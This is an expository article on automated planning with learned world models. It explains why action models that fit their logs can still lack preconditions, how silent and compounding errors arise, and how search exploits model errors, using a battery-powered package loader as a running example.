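# Planning with learned world models: wrong preconditions, silent failures and safety guarantees

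## World models, preconditions and silent failure

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. A program called a planner searches for this sequence using a world model, which predicts how an agent's actions change the environment, rather than by trying actions out in the world. It returns a sequence that the model predicts will reach the goal. Engineers have traditionally written these models by hand, which Juba, Le and Stern (2021) call "notoriously hard" in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*. A model can instead be learned from recordings of past behaviour, but it can match every recording and still be wrong in the situations where the planner relies on it.

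### States, actions and plans

A state is a description of the world at one moment. In symbolic planning it is a list of facts, each true or false, such as "package b is on the dock" or "the battery is charged". *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a work on verifiable robots, treats each fact as a yes-or-no function of the physical situation, so one symbolic state covers many physical ones. For example, on(book, table) is true wherever the book lies on the table. The list usually contains only the true facts, and any fact missing from it counts as false. Planning researchers call this the closed-world assumption.

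An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold before it can be carried out as described, and its effects are the facts it makes true or false. An action model lists both for every action. *Text2World* (2025), a benchmark in which language models write action models from prose descriptions, defines an action model as a set of facts that can vary and a set of actions, each with a name, typed parameters, preconditions and effects. Parameters let one entry cover many cases, so Load(p), where p can be any package, covers Load(a), Load(b) and so on. Researchers call an action with open parameters "lifted" and one with its parameters filled in "grounded".

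An action a is applicable in the current state s if all its preconditions, pre(a), hold in s. The next state is s updated with the effects of a, with every other fact unchanged. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable in the state produced by the earlier ones, that ends in a state containing the goal.

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson established this scheme in 1971 with a formalism called STRIPS, and the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) gave it a standard notation in 1998. A PDDL description consists of a domain, which defines the actions, and a problem, which specifies the objects, the initial state and the goal, so one domain can be used for any number of problems. An off-the-shelf planner uses a learned domain the same way as a hand-written one, and it has no other source of information about what the actions do.

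### The loading example

Suppose a battery-powered loader moves packages from a dock into a truck. The action Load(p) requires charged and on_dock(p) to be true. It makes in_truck(p) true and on_dock(p) false, and it also makes charged false because one lift drains the battery. The other action, Recharge, requires charged to be false and makes it true. Packages a and b start on the dock, the battery starts full, and the goal is to have both packages in the truck.

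A planner with the real rules begins at the initial state and looks for applicable actions. Load(a) and Load(b) are applicable, but Recharge is not, because the battery is already full. If the planner tries Load(a), it reaches a state in which a is in the truck, the battery is flat, and only Recharge is applicable. After Recharge, Load(b) is applicable again and reaches the goal. Starting with Load(b) works the same way with a and b swapped, so the shortest plan has three steps. Planners for realistic problems run the same loop but use estimates of the remaining distance to the goal, so that they do not have to try every sequence of actions.

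Suppose nobody has written the rules down, and we have only one log, a recorded sequence of states and actions, in which an operator ran Load(a), Recharge and Load(b).

| Moment | Facts that are true | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Start | charged, on_dock(a), on_dock(b) | Load(a) |
| After Load(a) | on_dock(b), in_truck(a) | Recharge |
| After Recharge | charged, on_dock(b), in_truck(a) | Load(b) |
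| End | in_truck(a), in_truck(b) | none |

Papers on the subject call such a log a trajectory and split it into triplets of state before, action and state after. This one gives three triplets, and every action in it works. The battery was charged both times Load ran, but we can't tell from the log whether Load needs a charged battery or this was a coincidence. Stern and Juba (2017) point out in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* that a fact that held before every recorded use of an action is not necessarily a precondition of it, and that the action may have no preconditions at all.

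### Neural world models

A neural world model has no list of preconditions to inspect. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the common design. A network compresses the history of observations and actions into an internal state. Given an action, it then outputs a probability distribution over the next internal state and, in some systems, over the next observation, the reward or a safety cost. Models differ widely in what they predict. Dreamer learns its behaviour from imagined sequences of compressed states, MuZero predicts only quantities that help to choose a move, such as reward and value, and Genie generates interactive scenes that respond to a user's actions. For planning, an optimiser or tree search uses the model to simulate many candidate action sequences and picks the one whose predicted future scores best.

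Neural world models differ most from PDDL when an action cannot work. In a symbolic model, an action with an unmet precondition has no next state, so the search cannot pass through it. A typical neural model predicts a next state for any action it receives. *VIDEAS* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing methods focus on predicting the future state and overlook whether the action was feasible, so the models predict success for infeasible actions.

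Tests on robot models support this. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robotic world models, describes a recording in which a robot tried to lift a milk carton and failed. The video model Wan2.2 instead generated a clean grasp and a successful lift, with no visual flaw to reveal the error. *MiraBench* attributes this to training on mostly successful manipulations. This is a single case, but *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) found that four released models from two architecture families made success-like predictions for actions verified to have failed. On a physical robot arm, 90% of the predictions for failed actions still resembled successes after further training on successful demonstrations alone, as measured by distance in the model's internal space. When the training also included altered actions, with outcomes verified by execution, the figure fell to 33%.

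Symbolic and neural models differ less sharply than they first seem to. The language-based models in *VIDEAS* state an action's preconditions in words, test each one against a text description of the scene, and predict the resulting change as a separate task. A symbolic model that lacks a real precondition has the same fault as the video model with the milk carton, because it predicts success for an action that will fail. However, somebody could at least check the symbolic model's written list of preconditions.

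### Consistent, permissive, safe and complete models

A consistent model contradicts nothing in the logs it was learned from. Juba and colleagues spell this out as three conditions on every recorded triplet: the action's preconditions all held in the state before, its effects all held in the state after, and nothing else changed. For logs that also contain failed attempts, *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) adds the condition that the model must forbid the action in the state where it failed. The loading log contains no failures, so this condition rules out no models. The real rules are consistent with the log, but so are various other models, including one in which Load(p) needs only on_dock(p).

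That second model is permissive, meaning that it allows an action in some states where the action does not actually work, here Load(b) with a flat battery. A safe action model never does this. Juba and colleagues define a model as safe if, whenever it allows an action a in a state s, a is actually applicable in s and the model correctly predicts the resulting state. Aineto and Scala call the same property soundness. For the loader, a model that requires charged, on_dock(p) and the absence of in_truck(p) is safe, provided that it also gets the effects right. The third condition is unnecessary but harmless, because a package on the dock is not in the truck.

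Any plan found with a safe model works in reality, but the model may rule out actions that would have worked. Aineto and Scala point out that a model whose actions have every fact and its opposite as preconditions is trivially safe, because it allows no actions at all.

A complete model, by contrast, allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. Every problem that is really solvable therefore has a plan in the model, but the plans it gives may fail. The model in which Load(p) needs only on_dock(p) is complete if its effects and its rules for Recharge are correct. A model that is both safe and complete allows exactly the transitions that the real rules allow.

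A permissive model can still be incomplete, because it can allow actions that are impossible in reality while ruling out ones that are possible. *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* (Stern, Lamanna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a truck that unloads packages. The real action requires the truck to be at the location and the package to be in the truck. The learned version instead requires both to be at the location, with the package already outside the truck. A planner using it could "unload" a package that is on the ground but not one in the truck.

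### Silent failure

A planner that uses a permissive model gets no warning of the error, because it tests preconditions, simulates effects and confirms that the goal is reached entirely inside the learned model. If the entry for Load lacks the precondition charged, a plan that leaves out Recharge passes every check. This is a false plan, meaning one that succeeds in the model but cannot be executed, or misses its goal, in the real environment. The survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues describes the same problem for safety, where a planner can report no violated constraint and still be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event.

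When an agent acts on a wrong precondition, the outcome depends on the environment. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026), a study of software agents, sorts the outcomes of actions into three classes. In a success, the action has the intended effect. In a clean failure, the action is refused or has no effect, and the agent learns of this and can recover. In a silent failure, the action has the wrong effect and the agent gets no signal of it. Althoubi's example is an agent that replaces lines 40 to 52 of a file after the contents have shifted by one line. The edit overwrites the wrong lines, and the agent reports success. In Althoubi's tests of edits addressed by line number, a one-line shift led to silent corruption in 99.1% of cases, whereas edits that had to match the surrounding code exactly failed cleanly.

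With a flat battery, the loader might raise an error without lifting, or it might drop package b beside the truck and log the job as done. Both failures are silent during planning, but only the second is also silent during execution.

Some plans fail even though no action is blocked. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for plans written by language models, separates immediate failures from latent ones. An agent that tries to chop without first fetching the knife fails immediately, because holding the knife is a precondition of chopping. An agent that forgets the baking powder can still mix and bake, but the cake does not rise. Agents usually execute a plan and replan after an error. This works for the missing knife, but the missing baking powder causes no error, and by the time anyone notices that the cake is flat, no further action will help.

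### Two senses of "verified precondition"

An obvious remedy is to require verified preconditions, but "verified" can describe either a rule or a fact at a particular time. A precondition is sufficient if someone has shown that the action works whenever the precondition holds. For example, Load(p) always succeeds given charged and on_dock(p). A precondition is confirmed if observation has shown that it holds now, as when the gauge reads full and the camera shows package b on the dock.

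Stern, Juba and Le prove that the conditions their algorithms extract from logs are sufficient to guarantee that the action works. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) describes a robot system that confirms preconditions before acting by turning each one into a question about what the robot sees. After acting, it checks the effects in the same way, for instance whether the robot is now holding the cup it tried to pick up.

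*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes a method that stores observed facts separately from a model's guesses and commits to a plan based only on the observed facts and what follows from them. Unobserved facts stay unknown. Under the closed-world assumption they would count as false, so an unchecked battery would count as flat, and the precondition for an action like Recharge would appear to hold.

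A safe plan needs verification of both the learned rules and the facts they are applied to. Suppose the learned rule for Load lacks the precondition charged. The robot can then confirm on_dock(b) with a perfect camera and still fail, because the rule doesn't require a battery check. If the rule is right but the battery gauge is stuck at full, the plan still fails because the robot relies on a false reading.

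Research on one kind tends to take the other for granted. Juba and colleagues assume that the agent observes the complete state, so confirmation takes no effort. Qu takes each plan's list of preconditions from whatever program proposed the plan, and proves a guarantee by assuming that a plan is feasible if it passes the check on correct facts.

Researchers have proposed three main ways to handle errors in learned models. The first is to plan only with preconditions that can be proved sufficient from the logs, and to forgo any action that the logs do not support. The second is to map the model's trust region, the set of states and actions in which its predictions are accurate enough for planning, and to keep plans inside it. The third is to check preconditions and effects while the plan is running, and to correct the model or the plan when an observation contradicts it.

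## Why a model that fits its logs can still be wrong

Logs rule out some models but usually leave more than one. In the loading example, several models are consistent with everything the operator did, and most of them would let the planner attempt a Load that fails. All of these models fit the log perfectly, so comparing their fit doesn't help to choose between them.

### What a log rules out

The conditions for consistency are easiest to state if we treat a state as a set of literals, where a literal is a fact or its negation. Let s be the state before an action a, and s′ the state after it. Let pre(a) be the literals that the model requires and eff(a) those that the action makes true. For Aineto and Scala, a model is consistent with a successful triplet (s, a, s′) if

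pre(a) ⊆ s and s′ = (s \ ¬eff(a)) ∪ eff(a),

where ¬eff(a) contains the opposite of each literal in eff(a), so that the effects overwrite the old state. A model is consistent with a failed attempt if pre(a) ⊄ s, meaning that at least one required literal was false.

Juba and colleagues derive three inference rules from the conditions that a successful action must satisfy. A literal that was false before the action cannot be a precondition, one that was false afterwards cannot be an effect, and one that was false before and true afterwards must be an effect. Successful actions can therefore prove that a literal is an effect, but they can only rule literals out as preconditions.

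The log fully determines the loader's effects but not its preconditions. Both times Load(p) ran, in_truck(p) became true, and on_dock(p) and charged became false. Three literals were true before both loadings: charged, on_dock(p) and not in_truck(p). Facts about the other package don't count, because a lifted precondition can mention only the action's own parameters. Any subset of these three literals, including the empty set, is a precondition consistent with the log. In general, k such literals leave 2^k candidates, so there are eight here.

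| Candidate precondition of Load(p) | States where it allows a Load that fails |
|---|---|
| nothing | battery flat, or package not on the dock |
| charged | package not on the dock |
| on_dock(p) | battery flat |
| not in_truck(p) | battery flat, or package in neither place |
| charged, not in_truck(p) | package in neither place |
| on_dock(p), not in_truck(p) | battery flat |
| charged, on_dock(p) | none |
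| charged, on_dock(p), not in_truck(p) | none |

Only the last two candidates are safe. The candidate with charged and not in_truck(p) would also work if every package were always on the dock or in the truck, but the definition of safety covers every state, including one where a package lies on the floor. Recharge also has two possible versions, since the log does not show whether it needs a flat battery. In total, 16 models fit the log, and two of them are safe.

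More successful logs can reduce k, because a literal drops out once the action succeeds without it, but they can't eliminate every unsafe candidate. The real preconditions hold before every success, so they never drop out. If an action has m real preconditions, at least 2^m candidates survive any number of successes, including the candidate with no preconditions. Only candidates that contain all m real preconditions are safe, which is one in every 2^m of the surviving candidates. For an action with five real preconditions, that is one in 32.

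Even the reduction in k is impossible with the loader's log, because a package on the dock is never in the truck, so not in_truck(p) holds before every successful Load. Ten thousand more loadings by the same careful operator would leave the same eight candidates.

### The strictest and the loosest hypothesis

A learner cannot list 2^k candidates when k is large. Aineto and Scala instead use version spaces, a method Tom Mitchell described in 1982, which stores only the strictest and loosest hypotheses consistent with the log. The strictest hypothesis requires every literal that was true before every success, while the loosest ones require as little as the log permits. Every hypothesis between them is also consistent. Before any data arrive, the strictest hypothesis requires every fact and its opposite, and the loosest requires nothing.

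After an action succeeds, the algorithm mainly loosens the strictest hypothesis by removing any literal that was false when the action worked. It also discards any loosest hypothesis that would have forbidden the action. After an action fails, the algorithm replaces each loosest hypothesis that would have allowed it with versions that each require one more literal. Each added literal must appear in the strictest hypothesis and have been false when the action failed.

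A few well-chosen failures can rule out candidates that ten thousand successes could not. Suppose the operator had tried Load(b) with a flat battery and failed. Of the three literals in the strictest hypothesis, only charged was false, so charged must be a precondition. This cuts the candidates from eight to four. The operator then recharges and tries to load package a, which is already in the truck. That fails too, but both on_dock(a) and not in_truck(a) were false, and the failure does not show which of them mattered. Three candidates remain, including two loosest hypotheses, one for each explanation. A third failure, with a charged battery and a package on the floor, shows that on_dock is required and leaves only the two safe candidates.

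When the two edges meet, only one hypothesis is left, and it must be the real one. If no hypothesis is left, either the log contains errors or the real rules do not fit the format. While several remain, a planner can use either edge. Juba and colleagues' SAM algorithm keeps the strictest hypothesis, which gives a safe model. The loose edge gives a complete model. If that edge has several hypotheses, the model must allow an action whenever any of them does. After the second failure above, it would require charged and either on_dock(p) or not in_truck(p).

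Logs of competent agents rarely contain the failures that this method needs. Aineto and Scala had a planner solve 20 problems in each of four domains. Every action in a valid plan works, so the solutions contained only successful actions, and the researchers had to produce failures by trying random actions in the states along the way. In the block-stacking domain they collected 66 successes and 882 failures. Failed actions do no damage in a simulator, but a warehouse operator would not let a loader fail hundreds of times to learn the preconditions of Load.

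Logs of competent behavior are also repetitive. In the original domains, the solutions yielded no new successes after the second problem, so Aineto and Scala had to add parameters to the actions to make the learning task harder.

### A learner that explained every trace

A log with missing facts rules out fewer models, which leaves the learner even more to choose from. Xiao, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Learning for Classical Planning from Partially Observed Traces*, measured how this can affect planning. They tested ARMS, a 2007 learner that converts logs into weighted logical constraints and searches for a model that satisfies as many as possible. For each of five standard domains, they generated 2,000 training problems and 100 test problems and solved them with the FF planner. They then hid anywhere from none to all of the facts in the intermediate states.

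The models that ARMS learned explained every training trace. Xiao and colleagues then gave these models to FF and ran the resulting plans under the real rules. These plans solved no test problems in four of the five domains. The exception was Zeno-Travel, which is about air travel.

In the Logistics domain, trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes fly between airports. ARMS wrongly learned that loading a truck at a location turns that location into an airport. A fact missing from a partly observed state may be false or just unrecorded, so such a state cannot rule out an extra effect. The planner therefore produced plans that loaded a truck in the city centre and then flew an aeroplane there, because the false effect of loading satisfied the flight's precondition that its destination be an airport.

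The usual accuracy scores barely revealed the problem. When at least a fifth of the facts in held-out Logistics traces were visible, ARMS predicted every true fact, and at least 90% of its predictions were correct. Those traces came from plans that work under the real rules, so they never included an aeroplane flying to a city centre.

Xiao and colleagues tested only five domains and were proposing a rival to ARMS, so their result is poor evidence of how often learners fail this completely. It does show that a model can fit thousands of traces and still be useless for planning. Their own learner also produced plans that failed, which they attribute to weak preconditions. For each action, it kept only the facts that were true in every recorded pre-state. It dropped the shared false facts because, with few recorded uses of an action, they made the preconditions too strict to satisfy. For the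 loader, the same shortcut would leave Recharge with no precondition, since its only requirement is that charged be false.

### Records that hide why an action worked

A log can be accurate in every entry and still leave out the reason things went well. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) uses a well-known medical example as a test case for models that people can read. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home with antibiotics and admit high-risk patients to hospital. One program learned readable rules, one of which assigned a lower risk of dying to patients with a history of asthma.

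Pneumonia patients with asthma really did look safer in the data. Caruana (2017) explains in *Transparent ML* that doctors considered these patients to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. The patients also tended to seek help sooner. If a hospital had used this pattern to send them home, it would have taken away the treatment that made them look safe. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers thought them too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead.

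In a later, more readable model, chest pain and heart disease also appeared to lower the risk, as asthma had, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk. The researchers believe the 1990s neural network had learned the same patterns without anyone noticing.

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the pneumonia model is correct for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The model predicts what will happen to patients under their usual care, which is what an insurer needs to know. Records of usual care do not show what will happen if the care changes, which a doctor needs to know to choose a treatment, just as a planner does to choose an action.

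An unrecorded precondition is harder to fix than a missing literal. Suppose a colleague steadied the package during every recorded Load, but the log has no fact for this. The real precondition appears in none of the eight candidates, so even the strictest candidate is unsafe. Juba and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent observes the complete state.

### Good routes from a poor map

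Neural sequence models can have the same problem without any written preconditions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a ride's origin, destination and turns. The researchers trained separate models on shortest routes, on shortest routes with some noise in the street lengths, and on random walks. Almost 100% of the predicted turns were legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible.

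But a next-turn test can be very easy to pass. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random holds no information about the board, yet makes a legal move in over 99% of states because columns are rarely full. Two states can also allow the same next move and differ only in which moves are legal many turns later.

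The researchers therefore tested longer sequences. If two partial routes have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with a correct map should accept the same continuations for both. On a scale where the true map scores 1, the random-walk model scored 0.50 and the shortest-route model 0.10. A street map reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist.

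Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route model's rides were valid. That fell to 69% when random legal turns replaced 1% of its choices, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. Detours affected the random-walk model far less, and 74% of its rides were still valid when random turns replaced three quarters of its choices.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk model and found an accurate map after all. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the network's activations at least 90% of the time. When they edited the encoded position, the network usually chose a turn that suited the new position, so it was using the map. The illegal turns arose mostly because the network failed to track the taxi's position, especially on long rides that were still far from their destination. Such states made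 up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that had produced the strange street map. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

This weakens the reconstructed street map as evidence, but only for the random-walk model. In the shortest-route model, the same method could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections. That model's smaller size and training set don't seem to explain the gap, because the figure was only 17.1% for the model trained on noisy shortest routes, which was as large as the random-walk model and had 31 million training sequences. The models trained on efficient driving had poor maps, probably because efficient drivers take only a small share of the routes the streets allow.

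Language models that write plans depend on their training data in a similar way. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on block-stacking and a simplified Logistics domain. After training on optimal plans, it reached 100% and 99% of the goals in held-out problems. They then stopped at a random step of each plan and compared the probabilities the model gave to every possible next action. The model ranked all valid actions above all invalid ones in only 9% of block-stacking plans and 4% of Logistics plans. After training on random walks, those figures were 80% and 82%.

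Simple classifiers could separate valid from invalid actions almost perfectly using the internal activations of any of these models, so the activations contained the information but it did not determine the output. Training on random walks did not fully solve the problem either. On problems with six blocks, one more than in training, the model trained on random walks reached none of the goals, while the model trained on optimal plans reached 59%.

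When several models fit the data, the learner's design can also determine which one it finds. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted held-out orbits with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict gravitational forces and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They got a different, meaningless law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems.

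*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that transformers can do better with three changes: continuous coordinates instead of the 2025 model's 7,000 bins per coordinate, noise added to the training inputs, and a limit on how much of the past the network could use. With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse to the orbit and extended it, much as Kepler did, while with a short history it represented the forces that Newton described. Both approaches predict orbits, so the failure in 2025 was not inherent to transformers. But Liu and colleagues knew in advance that the next position depends only on the last two, and somebody learning an unfamiliar domain would not know which restriction to impose.

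### Why held-out accuracy does not settle the matter

Researchers normally test a learned model on logs held out of training. Let err(s, a) be 1 if the model is wrong about action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. Let d_log(s, a) be the share of logged steps that take a in s, and d_plan(s, a) the same share for the planner's steps. The held-out test estimates the model's error rate on logged steps, which is the sum of d_log(s, a) × err(s, a) over all states and actions. Its error rate on the planner's steps is the sum of d_plan(s, a) × err(s, a). If the logs never include a certain action in a certain state, a model error there adds nothing to the first sum, however often the planner takes that action in that state.

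Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, show that a model can do well on test games and still be wrong about the rules. They trained 24 transformers on chess games, and those with the most training data chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on test games. They then played each model against a program that made only legal moves but picked those most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Every model made at least one illegal move. Against models trained on ten million random games, the program forced an illegal move in at least 97% of its 1,000 games.

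A model trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust at first, with the program beating it in fewer than 40% of games. When games opened with 60 random moves, the program won 86% of them. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that models trained on good play stay close to familiar positions, which hides their errors. Such training also cannot teach a model to distinguish illegal moves from legal but bad ones, because good players make neither.

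These figures overstate the danger for an ordinary planner, which does not search for errors as this program did. But the same model also replied with an illegal move in 11% of games against an opponent that moved at random, and in 50% after the random openings.

Searching for short plans also tends to lead a planner to where the model is wrong, because a missing precondition often makes a plan shorter. Under the real rules, the loader needs three steps to move both packages. In the model where Load(p) requires only on_dock(p), Load(a) followed by Load(b) reaches the goal in two. A planner looking for the shortest plan will choose to lift package b while the battery is flat. The operator never did this, so the model would still predict every Load correctly on held-out logs from that operator.

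## How one wrong action corrupts a whole plan

An entry in an action model can be wrong in four ways: it can lack a real precondition, contain an extra one, lack a real effect, or contain a false one. Some of these errors produce a plan that fails, while others leave the planner with no plan.

### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | Load does not require charged | Leaves out Recharge, so the second lift fails |
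| Extra precondition | Load requires a supervisor, because one was there for every recorded lift | Finds no plan when the supervisor is away |
| Missing effect | Load does not drain the battery | Leaves out Recharge, so the second lift fails |
| Missing effect | Recharge does not fill the battery | Finds no plan for two packages |
| False effect | Load drains the battery, although a new battery lasts all day | Adds a Recharge, which fails because the battery is still full |

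An extra precondition, such as having to call the supervisor first, only restricts the planner. If the model has an action for calling the supervisor, the planner adds that step, and the plan works but is longer than necessary. If the model has no such action, the planner finds no plan.

If a model has an action's effects wrong, the planner continues from a state that differs from the real one. It returns a plan that fails in practice if a later step relies on a fact that does not hold. For example, ARMS learned that loading a truck creates an airport, so a later step could rely on an airport that isn't there. The planner finds no plan if the model never makes a necessary fact true. Such errors can remain even when the logs are complete. If the truck's door was open before and after every recorded Load, the log fits both a model in which Load opens the door and one in which it doesn't.

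An overly strict model often produces no plan. The operator then knows that something needs attention, but not whether the model is too strict or the job is impossible. An overly permissive model returns a plan that looks like any other.

### A false plan from start to finish

Suppose two new packages, c and d, are on the dock, the battery is full, and the model is right except that Load lacks the precondition charged. As with packages a and b, the planner leaves out Recharge and returns the shorter plan, Load(c), Load(d).

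| Moment | Facts true in the model | Facts really true |
|---|---|---|
| Start | charged, on_dock(c), on_dock(d) | the same |
| After Load(c) | on_dock(d), in_truck(c) | the same |
| After Load(d) | in_truck(c), in_truck(d) | on_dock(d), in_truck(c) |

In the last row, we assume that a loader with a flat battery does nothing. The model correctly predicts that the battery is flat after the first lift, but its entry for Load doesn't list a charged battery as a precondition, so the planner doesn't check for one.

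In a longer plan, the failure may only show up at a later action. Suppose the plan next has the truck drive to a customer and unload both packages. Driving doesn't depend on package d, so the truck leaves without it. The plan then fails at Unload(d), even though the model describes that action correctly, and the truck would have to drive back to get the package.

Long plans also give errors more chances to occur. If each step had an independent 99% chance of working as predicted, a 50-step plan would succeed only about 61% of the time.

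### How small errors compound

A model that predicts numbers, such as positions and speeds, is usually slightly wrong everywhere. To see how these errors add up, let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct starting state. Let L be the factor by which a step can stretch an error, so that if the model applies the same action to two states a distance d apart, its predictions are at most L × d apart.

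Let e_t be the distance between the predicted and the real state after t steps. The next prediction starts from a state that is already off by e_t, which the step can stretch to L × e_t, and the model adds a new error of at most ε. So

e_(t+1) ≤ L × e_t + ε.

The planner starts from the real state, so e_0 = 0. The error is then at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two, and ε + Lε + L²ε after three. After H steps the sum is

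e_H ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

If L is exactly 1, the bound is εH. For a robot whose model is off by at most one centimetre per step, ε is 0.01 metres. After 50 steps, the bound is about 0.1 metres for L = 0.9, 0.5 metres for L = 1, and 11.6 metres for L = 1.1. The same one-step accuracy can therefore be more than enough for a system where errors shrink, such as a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, but useless for one where they grow, such as a robot balancing a pole.

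Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this bound also holds for models that predict probabilities. They also showed that L can be the smaller of the model's and the real environment's stretching factors. The error can reach the bound in deterministic linear models, but elsewhere it may stay well below it.

The bound needs ε to hold for every state and action, but logs can only be used to check the model's accuracy on the states and actions they contain. The bound also assumes that similar states lead to similar results, which is often false when actions have preconditions. A state where the battery has just enough charge to lift a package into the truck is almost identical to one where it has slightly too little, but the lift succeeds only in the first.

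Friction can act as a threshold of this kind. In *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) varied the friction under a simulated walking robot past the point where its gait collapsed. The robot's actual reward collapsed too, but their measure of how consistently the world model imagined its movements hardly changed. In effect, the model lacked the precondition that the ground must have enough grip.

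Errors compound more when the model has to predict from its own mistaken predictions. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out that a wrong prediction can be a state that could never occur, which the model has not been trained to handle. They trained a model to predict the result of a whole action sequence from the first, real state. When they used it to help train agents on three simulated control tasks, it did at least as well as a step-by-step model.

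Useful information can also fade during a long prediction. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* tested this in a lane-keeping agent by applying a simple classifier to the world model's internal states. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.85 on states that included a fresh observation but 0.71 after 15 imagined steps. The planner measured uncertainty by how much several copies of the model disagreed, but this disagreement was no better than chance at identifying obstacles.

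### Why search selects errors

The bound above applies to a fixed sequence of actions. A planner compares many sequences and keeps the one with the best score, so it tends to choose a plan that the model scores too high.

Suppose 100 plans are equally good, but the model's score for each has a random error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The errors average zero, and about two thirds of them are smaller than one point. But the planner picks the plan with the highest score, and that plan's error is about 2.5 points on average, or about 3.9 if there are 10,000 plans. The chosen plan is no better than the others; it just has the largest error in its favour. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

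The curse can do harm only when some plans are better than others, which is usually the case. Suppose one good plan competes with 100 plans that are each two points worse. With the same random errors, a bad plan gets the top score about two times in three. With 10,000 bad plans, this happens more than nine times in ten.

An error that raises every plan's score equally does not change which plan is chosen, so only differences between the errors matter. A missing precondition creates such a difference. In the loader's case, a search for the shortest plan will find the false one every time.

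Optimisers that plan with neural models have the same problem. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes how an optimiser favours action sequences that the model's errors make look better than they are, and so moves away from the actions in the training data. Some planners adjust a plan in small steps that improve its score. According to *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), this pushes the model into states that were absent from its training data, where its errors compound.

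*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes measuring a "model-exploitation rate", the share of failures in which the planner chose a plan with a high predicted value but a low real value. One of its test tasks is a kitchen routine in which early actions can change the hidden preconditions of later ones with no immediate visible sign.

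### Better predictions, worse plans

If planners exploit a model's errors, whether a more accurate model helps depends on which errors remain. Engineers usually train a world model to predict the next state and then use it to earn reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the gap between these two aims.

Researchers trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, and compared each model's accuracy with the reward a planner earned using it. Planners tended to earn more with more accurate models when accuracy was measured on expert runs, but there was no clear trend when it was measured on data from the full range of states.

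Lambert and colleagues then sabotaged one of the cart models by changing only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The planner's reward fell from 176 to 98, even though the model's accuracy on validation data rose slightly. Because the sabotage was deliberate, the experiment does not show how often training produces such a model by accident.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 46 papers on remedies. The most common approach was to train the model to predict the value of outcomes accurately, rather than every detail of the next state.

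*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of neural world model on four simulated tasks. It ran 300 action sequences from the same starting state and split the prediction error into a part common to all the sequences and a part that differed between them. The common part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the part that differed ranked the sequences better than correcting only the common part.

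This doesn't always hold. In a separate test with a fifth model, correcting the error shared by all sequences worked better on two tasks. A shared error in the scores can't change the planner's choice, but one in the predicted states can, because it may bring some sequences closer to the goal than others.

### Model, search or scoring rule

When the loader's plan fails, the fault must lie in the model, because the planner checked exactly whether the plan reached the goal. Many neural planners have no exact check and instead score a plan by how close its predicted outcome is to an image of the goal, measured in the model's internal space. They also cannot try every plan, so a common method samples action sequences at random, keeps the best-scoring ones, samples new ones near them, and repeats. A plan can therefore fail because the prediction was wrong, the search missed a better plan, or closeness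 to the image is a poor measure of progress.

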